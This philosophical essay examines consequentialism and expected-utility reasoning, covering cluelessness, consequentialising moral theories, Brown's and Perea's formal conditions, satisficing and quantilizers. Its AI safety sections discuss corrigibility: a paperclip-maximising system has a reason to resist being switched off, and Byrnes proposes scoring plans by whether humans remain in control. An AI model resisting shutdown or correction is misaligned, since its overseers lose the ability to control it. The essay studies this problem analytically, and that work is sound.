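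Small errors in probability matter in such cases because the stakes are large. Suppose an action might bring about an outcome worth a million on Jill's scale. Changing the probability of that outcome by one in ten thousand changes the action's expected utility by 100, which is more than the gap between drug A and drug B. Few people could estimate the probability of an event centuries away that precisely.

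If the agent's credences are too vague for a single number, a range of probabilities may fit them, and each action may have better expected consequences on some of these probabilities and worse on others. On one view, it is then indeterminate what the agent ought to do. On another, the agent may take any action that is best on at least one of the probabilities, which in practice could permit almost anything. *Bracketing Cluelessness* develops the intuition that agents should set aside the consequences they are clueless about. In one version, the agent ignores every beneficiary for whom they can't tell which action is best and decides by the rest. This can break the rule that an action is better if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. In another version, which keeps that rule, the agent looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries about whom they do have a view.

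Hájek is more hopeful. He compares actions to balls dropped through rows of pegs. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but moving the release point left moves the whole pile left. Likewise, people can be almost certain, without knowing either value, that giving to Oxfam has a higher expected value than a killing spree. This works when there is reason to think that one action shifts the odds in a good direction, but in Greaves's complex cases the agent can't tell whether one does. Hájek accepts that credences sometimes don't settle which action is better. In those cases, he says, there is no right answer for the agent to be ignorant of.

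### Tin foil and missing keys

The subjective reading gives the right answer for Jill, and it uses only the information she has. But people can have very strange credences. Fassio and Gao repeat an example from the philosopher Daniel Greco about a man who is completely convinced that Martians are targeting him and buys large quantities of tin foil to make protective hats. Buying the foil may well be his best option by his own credences, yet it is plainly irrational.

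The man is still choosing for the sake of consequences, because he buys the foil for what he expects it to do and would presumably stop if he came to believe that it attracted Martian rays. His case counts against the subjective reading only if that reading is meant as an account of *reasonable* choice.

To exclude the tin foil, Mason uses the beliefs and probabilities that a reasonable person would have in the agent's position. Holly Smith pointed out that Jackson's puzzle then returns in a new form. In Mason's version, Jill can choose a treatment that will probably make the patient lose a foot, or one of two others, one of which will cure the patient and the other kill him. This time a more reasonable doctor could work out which is which, but Jill can't. She knows that the first treatment is wrong by the reasonable doctor's standard, but she still shouldn't gamble on the other two. Mason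 accepts this. She thinks a standard can be correct even if some people can't work out how to meet it, and that a separate, subjective "ought" covers what they should do instead.

Defenders of the knowledge-based reading start from how people criticise each other. In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley (2008) imagine someone with a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery with a $5,000 prize. Offered a cent for it, the holder reasons that the ticket will lose, so a cent is better than nothing. Hawthorne and Stanley say this reasoning is absurd because the holder doesn't *know* that the ticket will lose, even though it almost certainly will.

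The sale is also a mistake on an ordinary expected-value calculation, because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. If someone instead offers five dollars for a ticket with an expected return of two dollars, selling is the right choice, but "I will lose" still seems a bad reason to sell. Hawthorne and Stanley conclude that people should treat something as a reason for acting only if they know it.

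Goldschmidt's *Foundations for Knowledge-Based Decision Theories* describes several ways to build this into the formula. In the version that Hawthorne and Stanley tentatively suggest, everything the agent knows gets a probability of 1. Jill knows that one of B and C is deadly but not which, so she should still choose A. Nobody can know that Martians are attacking if they aren't, so the man with the tin foil can no longer justify his action by his belief in an attack.

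Fassio and Gao think the theory fails in a similar way in another case. Grace is searching for her keys, which are in plain sight on an otherwise empty table. She looks straight at them without noticing them and goes on searching elsewhere. She knows only that the keys are somewhere in the room. Given what she knows, they are no more likely to be on the table than on the sofa, so the theory counts her search as rational. Fassio and Gao find this verdict as hard to accept as the one about the tin foil, though they note that other philosophers have different intuitions about such cases.

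An agent who gives everything they know a probability of 1 also ignores any remaining chance of error, however much is at stake. Goldschmidt describes a version by Moritz Schulz that requires more as the stakes rise, so that the agent must know that they know something.

### Beliefs that come before the act

If Jill's beliefs determine which action is right, the consequences may seem not to. Alicorn raises this challenge in *Deontology for Consequentialists*, an essay explaining theories on which some acts are wrong in themselves. According to Alicorn, a consequentialist theory evaluates an act by something that happens after it. The agent's state of knowledge comes before the act, and Alicorn lists it among the things that a *non*-consequentialist theory may use. A footnote adds that expected-utility consequentialism may not be "a real form of consequentialism at all".

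The best reply is that Jill uses her beliefs to judge how likely each effect is, and doesn't value the beliefs themselves, so they belong in the formula's P and not its U. Suppose she could take a pill that would make her certain, for no good reason, that drug B was the cure. She would then prescribe B, with an expected utility of 100 by her new credences. If all that mattered were acting on the right beliefs, she should take the pill. But she has to decide using her current credences, and by those, taking the pill gives John an even chance of being cured or dying, with an expected utility of 0, so she should refuse it and prescribe A.

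A laboratory test that identified the cure would leave her certain, as the pill would, but it would also help John. By her present credences, the test is sure to lead to a cure, worth 100, so she should accept any loss up to 10 to have it.

Alicorn's comparison shows the same difference. Two people condemn an act because they predict that it will have a bad result. The consequentialist stops there, but the other person also asks whether the agent knew about the result, intended it, or was at fault for not knowing. For the second person, the agent's state of mind matters to the verdict in its own right, not just as evidence of what will happen.

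Alicorn is right that expected utility doesn't take account of how a choice actually turns out. If two doctors in Jill's position both prescribe B, and one patient recovers while the other dies, expected utility gives both choices the same score. Anyone who insists that a consequentialist verdict must wait for the results should therefore deny that this verdict is consequentialist. But no rule for choosing could meet that requirement, since every choice comes before its results. Alicorn concedes that using expected utility is the closest anyone can come in practice to pursuing the best actual results.

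### Judging an act and deciding on one

Defenders of the objective reading can accept much of this by separating the standard for judging acts from the procedure for choosing them, a distinction R. Eugene Bales drew in 1971. They can say that B was the right drug and still advise doctors to choose by expected utility. Mason objects that prescribing A is not a way of aiming at the best result, since Jill knows A won't achieve it. That is true of a single patient, but if a hundred doctors in Jill's position gambled on B or C, about fifty patients would probably die, while none would die if all the doctors prescribed A. So someone who cares only about actual results has good reason to want doctors to choose by expected utility.

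Calculating expected utility is not always the best procedure, either. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics points out that calculating is itself an action, and that it takes time people could spend doing other good. Good tennis players rely on habit and become absorbed in the game, and someone planning dinner considers a few obvious options and picks one. Feldman argues that utilitarians who switch from actual to expected utility still face the objection that their theory is impractical. Jill's table has only three actions and two states, but most decisions would need a far larger one.

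Agents can most easily learn which procedures work best when results come back quickly, as in tennis. Nobody gets such feedback about effects a thousand years away, so an agent that is clueless about the long-term effects of its actions may be just as clueless about which procedures work best.

The best procedure might even be one that never considers consequences. In an example from the encyclopedia, a gas would turn everyone into people who keep promises and do their duty for its own sake, and who reject consequentialism on principle. If this would make the world better, then by the consequentialist standard people ought to release the gas. They would release it for its consequences, and afterwards they would produce better results than before without choosing anything for that reason.

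## Can every decision rule be redescribed as maximising something?

A walker who takes an umbrella every day, whatever the forecast, does not seem to choose it for its consequences, but can still be described as maximising a utility function. The function assigns 1 to every course of events in which the walker takes an umbrella every day, and 0 to all others. Leaving the umbrella at home this morning guarantees a 0, while taking it leaves a chance of a 1, so taking it has the higher expected utility in any weather.

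The trick works for any rule. A universe-history is a complete description of everything that happens from start to finish, including the agent's own acts. If d is a rule that prescribes an act in every situation, define the utility of a history h as follows:

U(h) = 1 if the agent does what d prescribes throughout h, and 0 if not.

An agent that follows d is certain to get a history worth 1. No history is worth more, so no other policy can have a higher expected utility. If d tells the agent to toss a coin between two acts, both acts count as obeying it, and both maximise expected utility.

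The 1 has to be assigned to the whole history, not to each act of obedience. If the walker scored a point for every morning with an umbrella, leaving it at home once might be worthwhile, because it could make room in the bag for medicine that would let the walker live, and carry an umbrella, for ten more years. When a single lapse reduces the total to 0, later mornings with an umbrella can't make up for it.

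In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the common argument that consistent agents maximise expected utility and that a very capable AI system would therefore pursue goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. A reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, breaks the objection into two claims, that all behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal. So maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system has a goal.

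### The Ten Commandments as a ranking

Moral philosophers call their version of this redescription "consequentialising". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* starts with a believer who thinks that acts are right if they accord with God's will, and that God wills people to keep the Ten Commandments. To consequentialise this view, we rank every outcome in which the agent breaks no commandment above every outcome in which the agent breaks one. We then call an act right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. The same lies and murders are wrong under both theories.

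Redescribing a ban on lying as a rule that maximises something works only if the outcome of a lie includes the lie itself. Utilitarians tend to think of an outcome as whatever the act causes, but philosophers now usually count everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. With this broader definition, the Footian Procedure, named after the philosopher Philippa Foot, can redescribe any theory. It ranks the outcome of each act the theory permits above the outcomes of the alternatives it forbids. Alicorn, in *Deontology for Consequentialists*, calls the result a "consequentialist doppelganger". To follow the doppelganger of theory X, you work out what the world would look like if you followed X, then act to bring that world about.

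Philosophers redescribe moral theories as consequentialist for different reasons. Some like the idea that people may always do what leads to the outcome they ought to prefer, but dislike what utilitarians conclude from it, so they look for a better ranking of outcomes. James Dreier thinks a theory and its consequentialist version are the same theory in different notation, just as 100°C and 212°F are the same temperature. Seth Lazar just finds the translation useful. His own theory is based on duties and covers cases where he knows all the facts. Once he has turned it into a ranking, he can multiply by probabilities to work out what it implies when he doesn't know all the facts.

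The same method can redescribe utilitarianism as a Kantian theory. A Kantian holds that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. If we add the assumption that an act shows this respect exactly when it maximises pleasure, we get a Kantian theory that agrees with utilitarianism about every act. This doesn't prove that utilitarians are really Kantians, so the first translation doesn't prove that Kantians are really consequentialists.

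### Spines and kidneys

Alicorn uses a comparison from biology to explain the problem. If every animal with a spine had kidneys, and every animal with kidneys had a spine, someone could define "has kidneys" as "has a spine" and never misclassify an animal. The definition would still be wrong, because it describes a different part of the body. In the same way, a doppelganger can approve all the right acts but leave out the reasons they are right. For example, someone who won't lie because people have a right to the truth is not trying to maximise anything.

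The reasons for following a rule matter when beliefs change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a utilitarian with a believer who thinks that God, being good, wants people to maximise pleasure. Both approve the same acts. But a believer who became convinced that God wanted people to torture children for fun would have to conclude that this was right, while the utilitarian would have no reason to change their mind.

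A ranking of outcomes may also depend on a prior verdict about which acts are wrong. W. D. Ross thought that broken promises are bad only because it is wrong to break a promise. If so, a ranking that puts broken promises at the bottom only records that verdict. The function that gives 1 for obedience and 0 for disobedience is an extreme case, since nobody can fill in its values without first looking up what the rule prescribes. Working out U from the prescribed action reverses the formula, in which the agent works out the action from U and P.

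Philosophers who consequentialise in earnest reply that Ross has the order of explanation backwards, and that people have reasons to act because they have reasons to prefer some outcomes to others. This reply is persuasive when the ranking of outcomes has independent support. For example, it makes sense for a parent to prefer that their own child survives a shipwreck, whether or not the parent can do anything about it. Nobody has offered such support for preferring histories in which a creature twitches in one exact pattern.

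A ranking with independent content also lets us predict behaviour. If we know that a walker wants to stay dry, we can guess what that walker will do about a leaking tent. Someone who really wanted a lifetime of carrying umbrellas would buy a spare and stay off windy bridges, and would change these plans on learning that the spare was faulty. The habitual walker does none of this. To fit the walker exactly, the made-up utility function has to give 0 to histories in which the walker buys a spare, because buying one isn't part of the habit. Since the function has to copy the habit in every detail, we can't learn anything from it about the walker that we didn't already know from the habit.

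### Three conditions on a ranking

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some moral theories can't be redescribed as maximising something, even if the redescription only has to match their verdicts. To make things as easy as he can for his opponents, he lets "the good" stand for whatever people ought to maximise, if anything. The claim that people ought to maximise the good then sounds empty, but it can still be false, because there may be no single thing that a given moral theory tells everyone to maximise. Brown compares it to "the substance released by burning is released by burning", which also sounds empty but is false because the supposed substance, which eighteenth-century chemists called phlogiston, doesn't exist.

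In Brown's model, a choice consists of a person and a finite set of possible worlds, each of them the outcome of one available act. A moral theory picks out the worlds the person may choose. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of all possible worlds such that, in every choice, people may choose the top-ranked worlds and no others. Brown proves that this holds exactly when the theory meets three conditions:

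- Agent neutrality: any two people who face the same set of worlds may choose the same ones.
- No moral dilemmas: in every choice, there is at least one world the person may choose.
- Dominance: if a person may choose x but not y when both are available, then that person may never choose y when x is available.

These conditions produce a ranking of options. One option, x, ranks at least as high as another, y, if people may choose x when x and y are the only options. Because there are no dilemmas, every pair gets a ranking. The ranking also can't be circular. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, then when all three were available, each would face an option that beats it, so by dominance people could choose none of them. That would be a dilemma, which the second condition rules out. Agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

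A theory is not **agent-neutral** if it forbids people to violate a right even to prevent more violations by others. Imagine one world in which only Abe violates a right and another in which only Bert does. On such a theory, each man ought to choose the world where the other is the violator.

The usual repair gives each person their own ranking of outcomes. Most people think Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. A shared ranking that counts broken promises as bad doesn't give this result, because two broken promises are worse than one. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so perhaps he should rank keeping his promise above Bert and Carl keeping theirs.

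Brown tries to build this in by ranking pairs of a world and a person, but too many rankings then fit. Nobody has to choose between being Abe in one world and being Bert in another, so how those pairs rank against each other doesn't affect any verdict. He concludes that such theories give each person something different to maximise, and so have no single thing that counts as the good. Others disagree. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends a form of consequentialism that is agent-neutral and still contains such constraints, because it assesses states from a first-person point of view. Dougherty (2013) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that theories of duty can be agent-neutral too.

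This dispute hardly matters for the structural sense of "consequentialist". The miser and the saint with the umbrella also ranked outcomes differently, and both followed the formula. The other two conditions matter more here because a single agent can break them.

**No moral dilemmas** fails for a theory that absolutely forbids violating any right, if it recognises so many rights that people sometimes can't avoid violating one and so act wrongly whatever they do. The formula never gives that result, because at least one option in any finite list has the highest score. Martin Peterson has suggested a circular ranking, in which every option is worse than some other. This makes every option wrong, but it also leaves no best option, and Brown doesn't accept circular rankings.

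Another way to allow dilemmas is to let some outcomes be incomparable, so that no option is at least as good as all the others. Brown replies that an option is still one of the best if no other option is better, so a consequentialist must allow people to choose it. In Brown's example, someone promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes them to Salisbury Cathedral. The visitor later decides that the cathedral and Stonehenge can't be compared, but has no complaint, because no sight is more impressive than the cathedral.

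**Dominance** fails for a theory that requires only good enough results. In Brown's example, people may choose any world with at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available.

| | Well-being | Worlds 1, 2 and 3 available | Worlds 1, 2 and 4 available |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 100 | allowed | allowed |
| World 2 | 80 | not allowed | allowed |
| World 3 | 120 | allowed | – |
| World 4 | 60 | – | not allowed |

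When World 3 is available, the threshold is 96, and World 2 falls short of it. Without World 3, the threshold drops to 80, which World 2 just reaches. So World 1 beats World 2 in the first choice but only ties with it in the second, although neither world has changed. No single ranking of the worlds can give both results.

### The last apple

Good manners can break the same condition. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who is offered a bowl of fruit. The guest takes an apple if there are two in the bowl, but takes nothing if there is only one, because it would be rude to take the last apple.

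In economics, contraction consistency requires that someone who picks an option from a menu still pick it when the menu shrinks, as long as the option remains. The guest violates this condition by taking an apple when there are two in the bowl but taking nothing when only that apple is left. The guest also violates Brown's dominance condition. Taking nothing beats taking the apple when it is the only one in the bowl, so the condition rules out taking that apple whenever taking nothing is possible, yet the guest takes it when there are two.

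We can fix this by describing the outcomes more fully. "Taking an apple" can mean taking one and leaving another for somebody else, or taking the last one. The guest likes the first best, then taking nothing, then taking the last apple. This ranking never changes, and the guest always picks the highest available option.

That seems a fair description of the guest, but the same repair would work for almost any rule. World 2 could become two outcomes, "World 2 when World 3 was available" and "World 2 when it wasn't". If every outcome includes the whole menu, no outcome ever appears on two different menus, which leaves nothing to compare under dominance. Shah's trick avoids Brown's conditions in this way, because a universe-history includes the bowl and everything in it, so a history in which the guest faced one apple can't also be an option for a guest who faces two.

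Brown avoids this by assuming that any set of worlds could be a menu for anyone. He admits this is unrealistic, since nobody could choose a world in which they had never existed. But if we allowed only realistic menus, the worlds Abe could choose might never be worlds Bert could choose, and we would then have nothing to compare when testing for agent neutrality either.

Whether the finer description is fair depends on the agent. Suppose the guest learns that the host is about to refill the bowl. A guest who wants to leave some for the others will now take the last apple, while one who follows a rule against emptying bowls will still refuse. The first guest's choice changes with what the guest knows about its effects, which gives us a reason to count the effect on the others as part of the outcome.

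### The slammed door

In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea (2025) requires the modeller to decide how finely to divide outcomes before asking whether someone is a consequentialist. The modeller does this by specifying what Perea calls a consequence structure, which lists the possible consequences and assigns one to every combination of strategies the agent and the other players might follow. Two combinations with the same consequence do not differ in any way that matters to the agent.

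In Perea's main example, a man is arguing with his friend Barbara. He can stay, leave calmly, or leave and slam the door. If he stays, Barbara will either shout at him or make her point without shouting. The utilities below follow one of Perea's versions of the example.

| | Barbara would shout | Barbara wouldn't shout |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 |
| Leave and slam the door | 6 | 2 |
| Leave calmly | 5 | 4 |

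If he thinks Barbara would have shouted, he slams the door. If he thinks she wouldn't have, he leaves calmly. But once he has left, she does neither. Game theorists usually take a consequence to be the sequence of moves that the players actually make. On that structure, "he left and slammed the door" is a single consequence whatever Barbara would have done, so her temper should make no difference to whether he slams it. He is therefore not a consequentialist. On a finer structure, slamming the door on someone who would have shouted is one consequence, and slamming it on someone who wouldn't is another. On that structure he is a consequentialist. (Whether it is reasonable to care about what would have happened on a path nobody took is a separate dispute.)

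Suppose the 6 were a 3. Slamming the door would still have a utility of 3 in one column and 2 in the other, which misleadingly suggests that Barbara's temper matters. But adding 1 to every number in the second column gives slamming the door a utility of 3 in both columns and leaving calmly a utility of 5 in both. Adding the same amount to a whole column never changes how the man's options compare, so this man is a consequentialist even on the coarser structure.

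Perea defines consequentialism without mentioning utilities. Given a belief about what the others will do, each strategy leads to each consequence with a certain probability. The agent's ranking of two strategies must depend only on those probabilities. So if a change of belief leaves those probabilities unchanged for both strategies, the ranking must stay the same. Perea calls this *preference-based* consequentialism, and he thinks it captures the original idea that people judge an act solely by its possible consequences.

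The formula also requires a single utility function on consequences that produces all the agent's rankings. Perea calls this *utility-based* consequentialism. Any agent who satisfies it also satisfies the preference-based version, but he shows with a three-player game that the reverse isn't always true. One player has three strategies, and the other two players' moves create four possible states. In this simplified version of his tables, each letter is a consequence, and each number is the utility of a strategy in a state.

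| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First strategy | a: −1 | b: 0 | a: 1 | c: 0 |
| Second strategy | d: 0 | e: 0 | f: 0 | e: 0 |
| Third strategy | g: 0 | g: 0 | h: 0 | h: 0 |

In the comparison between the first and third strategies, the player prefers g to a in state 1 and a to h in state 3, so g should be better than h. In the comparison between the second and third, the player is indifferent between e and g in state 2 and between e and h in state 4, so g should be exactly as good as h. No set of utilities for the eight consequences can make both of these true.

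The player still meets the preference-based definition. For any two of the strategies, the probabilities of their consequences determine the player's whole belief. With the first and second strategies, for example, the chances of b and c are the chances of states 2 and 4, and the chances of d and f are the chances of states 1 and 3. The definition covers cases where two different beliefs agree on the consequence probabilities of both strategies, and the player never faces such a case.

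So someone can consider only consequences in each comparison and still fail to maximise any utility function on those consequences, because their strengths of preference don't, in Perea's terms, add up. The strength of the preference for g over h should be the same whether we reach it through a or through e.

Perea proves that the two definitions agree in simpler games, where the player has only two strategies, or everyone can see all past moves, or there are only two players and neither forgets what they did and knew. The proof uses the usual structure, in which consequences are sequences of actual moves. It also assumes that the player has an expected utility for every strategy and that no strategy is at least as good as another under every belief and better under some. In other games, theorists who assign a utility to the end of every path assume more than that players care only about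 consequences.

Perea follows the economist Peter Hammond, who thought that consequences should contain everything the agent cares about, so he doesn't claim that one structure is right for everybody. A chess player who cares only about the result can treat all won games as one consequence, while a player who also cares about how the game went needs a finer division. But if a modeller chooses the structure after seeing what somebody did, any behaviour will again count as consequentialist. The man who slams the door becomes a consequentialist because we add Barbara's temper to the list of things that matter to him. To test the claim, we'd need other evidence that her temper matters to him, or a new choice to predict.

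### Pizza and paperclips

Fixing the structure for everyone would stop people from choosing it to suit the behaviour. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, uses "consequentialist" for preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, and especially long after. He contrasts these with preferences that can depend on anything else, including what happens along the way.

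In an essay, Yudkowsky describes a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, a cent to swap that for a mushroom pizza, and another cent to swap back to pineapple. The customer can keep swapping forever, paying each time only to return to a pizza they already had. Economists call this a money pump, and Yudkowsky uses it to show why preferences shouldn't be circular.

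Byrnes points out that this assumes the customer cares about which pizza they end up with. If the customer doesn't care about pizza but loves making the waiter run to the kitchen, a cent is a low price for each trip. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, makes a similar joke about an airline that boasts of having money-pumped its passengers. Travellers who buy a return ticket end up where they started with less money, and they don't mind.

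Redescribing any rule as maximising something mostly fails if only future states count. A rule against turning left now corresponds to a ranking of histories in which every history where the agent turns left now is tied for last. But it doesn't correspond to a ranking of how things stand a century from now, unless the turn leaves some trace.

Byrnes draws the distinction because of a problem in AI safety. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it doesn't try to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, and doesn't try to get itself switched off either. They have found it hard to write a utility function over future states that makes a system corrigible. For example, a system whose goal is for as many paperclips as possible to eventually exist has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can make more paperclips if it keeps running.

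Byrnes suggests an AI system that scores each plan twice, once for how well it fits the idea "there will be lots of paperclips" and once for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", and then chooses a plan that does well on both. The first idea is about a future state, but he argues that the second is about the whole period and not just how it ends. A system could satisfy "the humans will end up in control" by taking over now and handing control back in a hundred years, but the word "remain" rules this out. He doesn't claim to have shown that the proposal would work, and he considers it an open question how a system could learn such a concept reliably.

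Several readers thought he had drawn the line in the wrong place. One replied that a preference about a whole history is still a preference about consequences in the physical world, and might even be the purest form of consequentialism. This reader would call a preference consequentialist if it ranks policies only by the histories they lead to. Wanting a particular number inside a neural network to be as large as possible would then not be consequentialist, because it concerns the policy itself. The same goes for a preference that, in a history where nobody presses the button, the system *would* have switched off if someone had.

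Another reader objected that states contain records. If someone wrote down every event in a book as it happened, a preference about the book's contents a thousand years from now could replace a preference about the whole thousand years. An agent that could forge the book could satisfy the first preference without satisfying the second, but the reader thought the world contains too many records for anyone to alter all of them consistently.

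The readers seem right about the word, at least as the formula defines it. A system that wants people to remain in control has to forecast which plans would keep them in control, and it should drop a plan when it learns that the plan wouldn't. It is choosing plans for their consequences, even though those consequences are spread over time. By contrast, an agent needs no forecast to follow the rule against turning left. Byrnes's distinction still matters for predicting behaviour, because an agent that cares only about the distant future will accept almost anything in the meantime, unlike one that also cares about what happens along the way.

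### What Yudkowsky meant

In 2025 Byrnes and other researchers argued online about Byrnes's claim that Yudkowsky expects advanced AI systems to care purely about future states. One commenter answered that Yudkowsky usually stipulates what the agent in an example cares about. In one example, he assumes that a hospital administrator cares only about the number of lives saved. He also allows that someone may prefer particular apples to others, and that it isn't mathematically improper to value the feeling of certainty while making a decision, though he doubts that the feeling should count for much when lives are at stake.

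A second commenter thought that Yudkowsky's utility functions apply to whole worlds or histories, and proposed calling the narrower view "farfuturepumping". In response to Byrnes, this commenter argued that someone has to write down how an AI system would trade off its task against staying under human control, not just say that it could care about both. The commenter added that a powerful system might find a plan that scores well on that trade-off but that nobody wants.

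Byrnes wrote in a caveat added to his article that he strongly suspected Yudkowsky would answer correctly if asked directly whether maximising utility rules out any behaviour. With much less confidence, he guessed that Yudkowsky had not fully applied that answer in the rest of his thinking. Byrnes also agreed that he had no worked-out utility function to offer. By then the two sides disagreed much more about how to interpret Yudkowsky than about utility functions.

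Yudkowsky's reply to Shah is about how agents come to exist. He says an AI system could in principle prefer histories in which it trades fruit in circles, but training that grades later outcomes would weed out such preferences, because running in circles earns poor grades. Natural selection has done much the same to animals. This seems a good reason to expect trained systems to care about outcomes, but it relies on how they are trained. As another commenter pointed out, the full argument has to establish first that the agent cares about outcomes, and then that an agent that cares about outcomes will behave in certain ways. The mathematics of expected utility supports only the second step.

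The same discussion produced an example of what happens without the first part. Students in a classroom trade on a pretend stock market. They all want the prices to match their favourite silly numbers, and they don't care about ending up with the most pretend money, so many easy profits would go unclaimed. Somebody replied that these students would soon run out of money and that anyone who traded consistently would come to dominate the market. That is probably true if a few such traders are in the class, but going broke wouldn't make the other students start caring about the money.

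## Do rule-followers, satisficers and imitators count?

We learn more by fixing the utilities first and then comparing what different rules prescribe, because anyone can make up a utility function to fit a rule once they know what it prescribes. Suppose the treasurer of a village club needs money for a new roof and thinks of ten plans, in the order below. The middle column gives the treasurer's estimate of each plan's expected utility, and the last column gives the chance that a typical treasurer would choose it.

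| Plan | Expected utility | Chance that a typical treasurer chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Cake stall | 20 | 15% |
| Raffle | 40 | 20% |
| Jumble sale | 30 | 20% |
| Sponsored walk | 55 | 10% |
| Letter to former members | 50 | 10% |
| Concert | 60 | 10% |
| Wait a year | 0 | 5% |
| Auction | 70 | 5% |
| Grant application | 75 | 4% |
| False appeal | 100 | 1% |

In the false appeal, the treasurer tells the whole county that the roof is about to fall in on the children's playgroup. This plan has the highest score, so a treasurer who follows the formula will choose it.

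### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. With a threshold of 50, the treasurer rejects the cake stall, the raffle and the jumble sale, then chooses the sponsored walk without considering the concert. A treasurer who went through the same list backwards would make the false appeal. The treasurer could choose any of the six plans worth at least 50 if it came to mind first.

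With a threshold of 80, only the false appeal passes, so the order no longer matters. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) set the threshold halfway between the best and second-best options (87.5 here) and note that satisficing then becomes equivalent to optimising. But setting it there requires knowing roughly how good those two options are.

If the threshold is 120, no option meets it, and the treasurer needs a further rule. Shinriki and colleagues study an agent that learns each option's average result by trying the options repeatedly. It multiplies each option's surplus or shortfall against the target by the share of past attempts spent on that option, then picks the option with the highest score. This is always an argmax, but not of expected utility. Suppose half the attempts were auctions, which average 70, and a tenth were cake stalls,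 which average 20. The auction scores 0.5 × (70 − 120) = −25 and the cake stall scores 0.1 × (20 − 120) = −10, so the agent holds a cake stall. While every option falls short, the agent keeps returning to neglected ones and never settles on one.

Stopping early can also be the best choice. In a lecture example from Columbia University, a buyer has found a pretty good used car, but the lot has 1,000 others, and each takes time and effort to look at. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, showed that the optimal strategy in a broad class of such problems is a reservation price rule, a threshold like Simon's. The right threshold is the value at which the expected gain from one more look exactly offsets the time and effort it takes.

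Suppose each new plan is equally likely to have any of the ten values in the table, whatever the earlier plans were worth. If the treasurer already has a plan worth 50, five of the ten values would be improvements, by 5, 10, 20, 25 and 50. The average gain across all ten values is 11. So if working out another plan costs 11, the treasurer should accept anything worth 50 or more. This treasurer is a maximiser who counts search costs and treats "keep looking" as one of the options.

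We can distinguish this treasurer from one with a fixed standard of 50 by lowering the cost of searching. If it falls to 1, the maximiser's threshold should rise to 90, while the other treasurer's stays at 50. *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) reports an experiment in which people chose among sums of money written as strings of additions and subtractions, so it took effort to work out each one's value. Most people searched one option at a time and stopped when they found a satisfactory amount, and this amount shifted systematically when the researchers changed the conditions. That is evidence against a fixed standard, but it doesn't show that people set their thresholds at the best level.

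To tell whether people satisfice, researchers need to know how they searched as well as what they chose, because almost any final choice fits a satisficer with a low enough threshold who happened to see that option first. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) gives two predictions that search records can test. If people satisfice, they should choose the last option they looked at, unless they looked at everything, and the value of the best option they have seen so far should predict whether they keep looking.

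A satisficer with a fixed threshold uses forecasts to judge plans by their outcomes. The treasurer, for example, will drop the sponsored walk on learning that it would be worth only 40. But the treasurer doesn't take the best option, and a forecast affects the choice only if it moves a plan across the threshold.

Thresholds can also work without a single utility scale. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) models an agent that accepts a state of affairs only if it is good enough by each of the agent's values separately. A treasurer of this kind might require a plan to raise a certain amount of money and to be reasonably good fun, without deciding how much money a given amount of fun is worth. The formula requires the treasurer to decide this, because U is a single number.

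Satisficing doesn't guarantee moderate behaviour, either. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, mentions the objection that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser. For the treasurer, hiring a ruthless professional fundraiser would meet almost any threshold.

### Drawing from the top of the list

Taylor's alternative, published in 2016, is the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The quantilizer sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and draws an action at random from that part.

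The last column of the table is the base distribution. The top 10% consists of the false appeal (1%), the grant application (4%) and the auction (5%). A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has a 10% chance of making the false appeal, a 40% chance of applying for the grant and a 50% chance of holding the auction. When q is 1, every action stays in and the quantilizer imitates a typical treasurer. When q is 0.01, only the false appeal is left. As q shrinks, a quantilizer's choice approaches the best action that has any chance in the base distribution.

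Now suppose the treasurer's estimates leave something out. Donors will discover the lie, and the damage to the club will cost 500.

| q | Expected utility by the treasurer's estimates | Expected hidden cost | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 41 | 5 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 10 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.01 (here, the argmax) | 100 | 500 | −400 |

The hidden cost at each q is 1/q times the cost of imitation. Taylor proved that it can never be more than that. Write D(a) for the base probability of an action and Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing it. The quantilizer divides the probabilities of the actions it keeps by q, so that they add up to 1 again. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part above it counts.) So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before: Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiply both sides by the action's hidden cost c(a),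 which is never negative, and add up over all the actions:

Σₐ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σₐ D(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. The proof doesn't require knowing which actions have hidden costs or how large those costs are.

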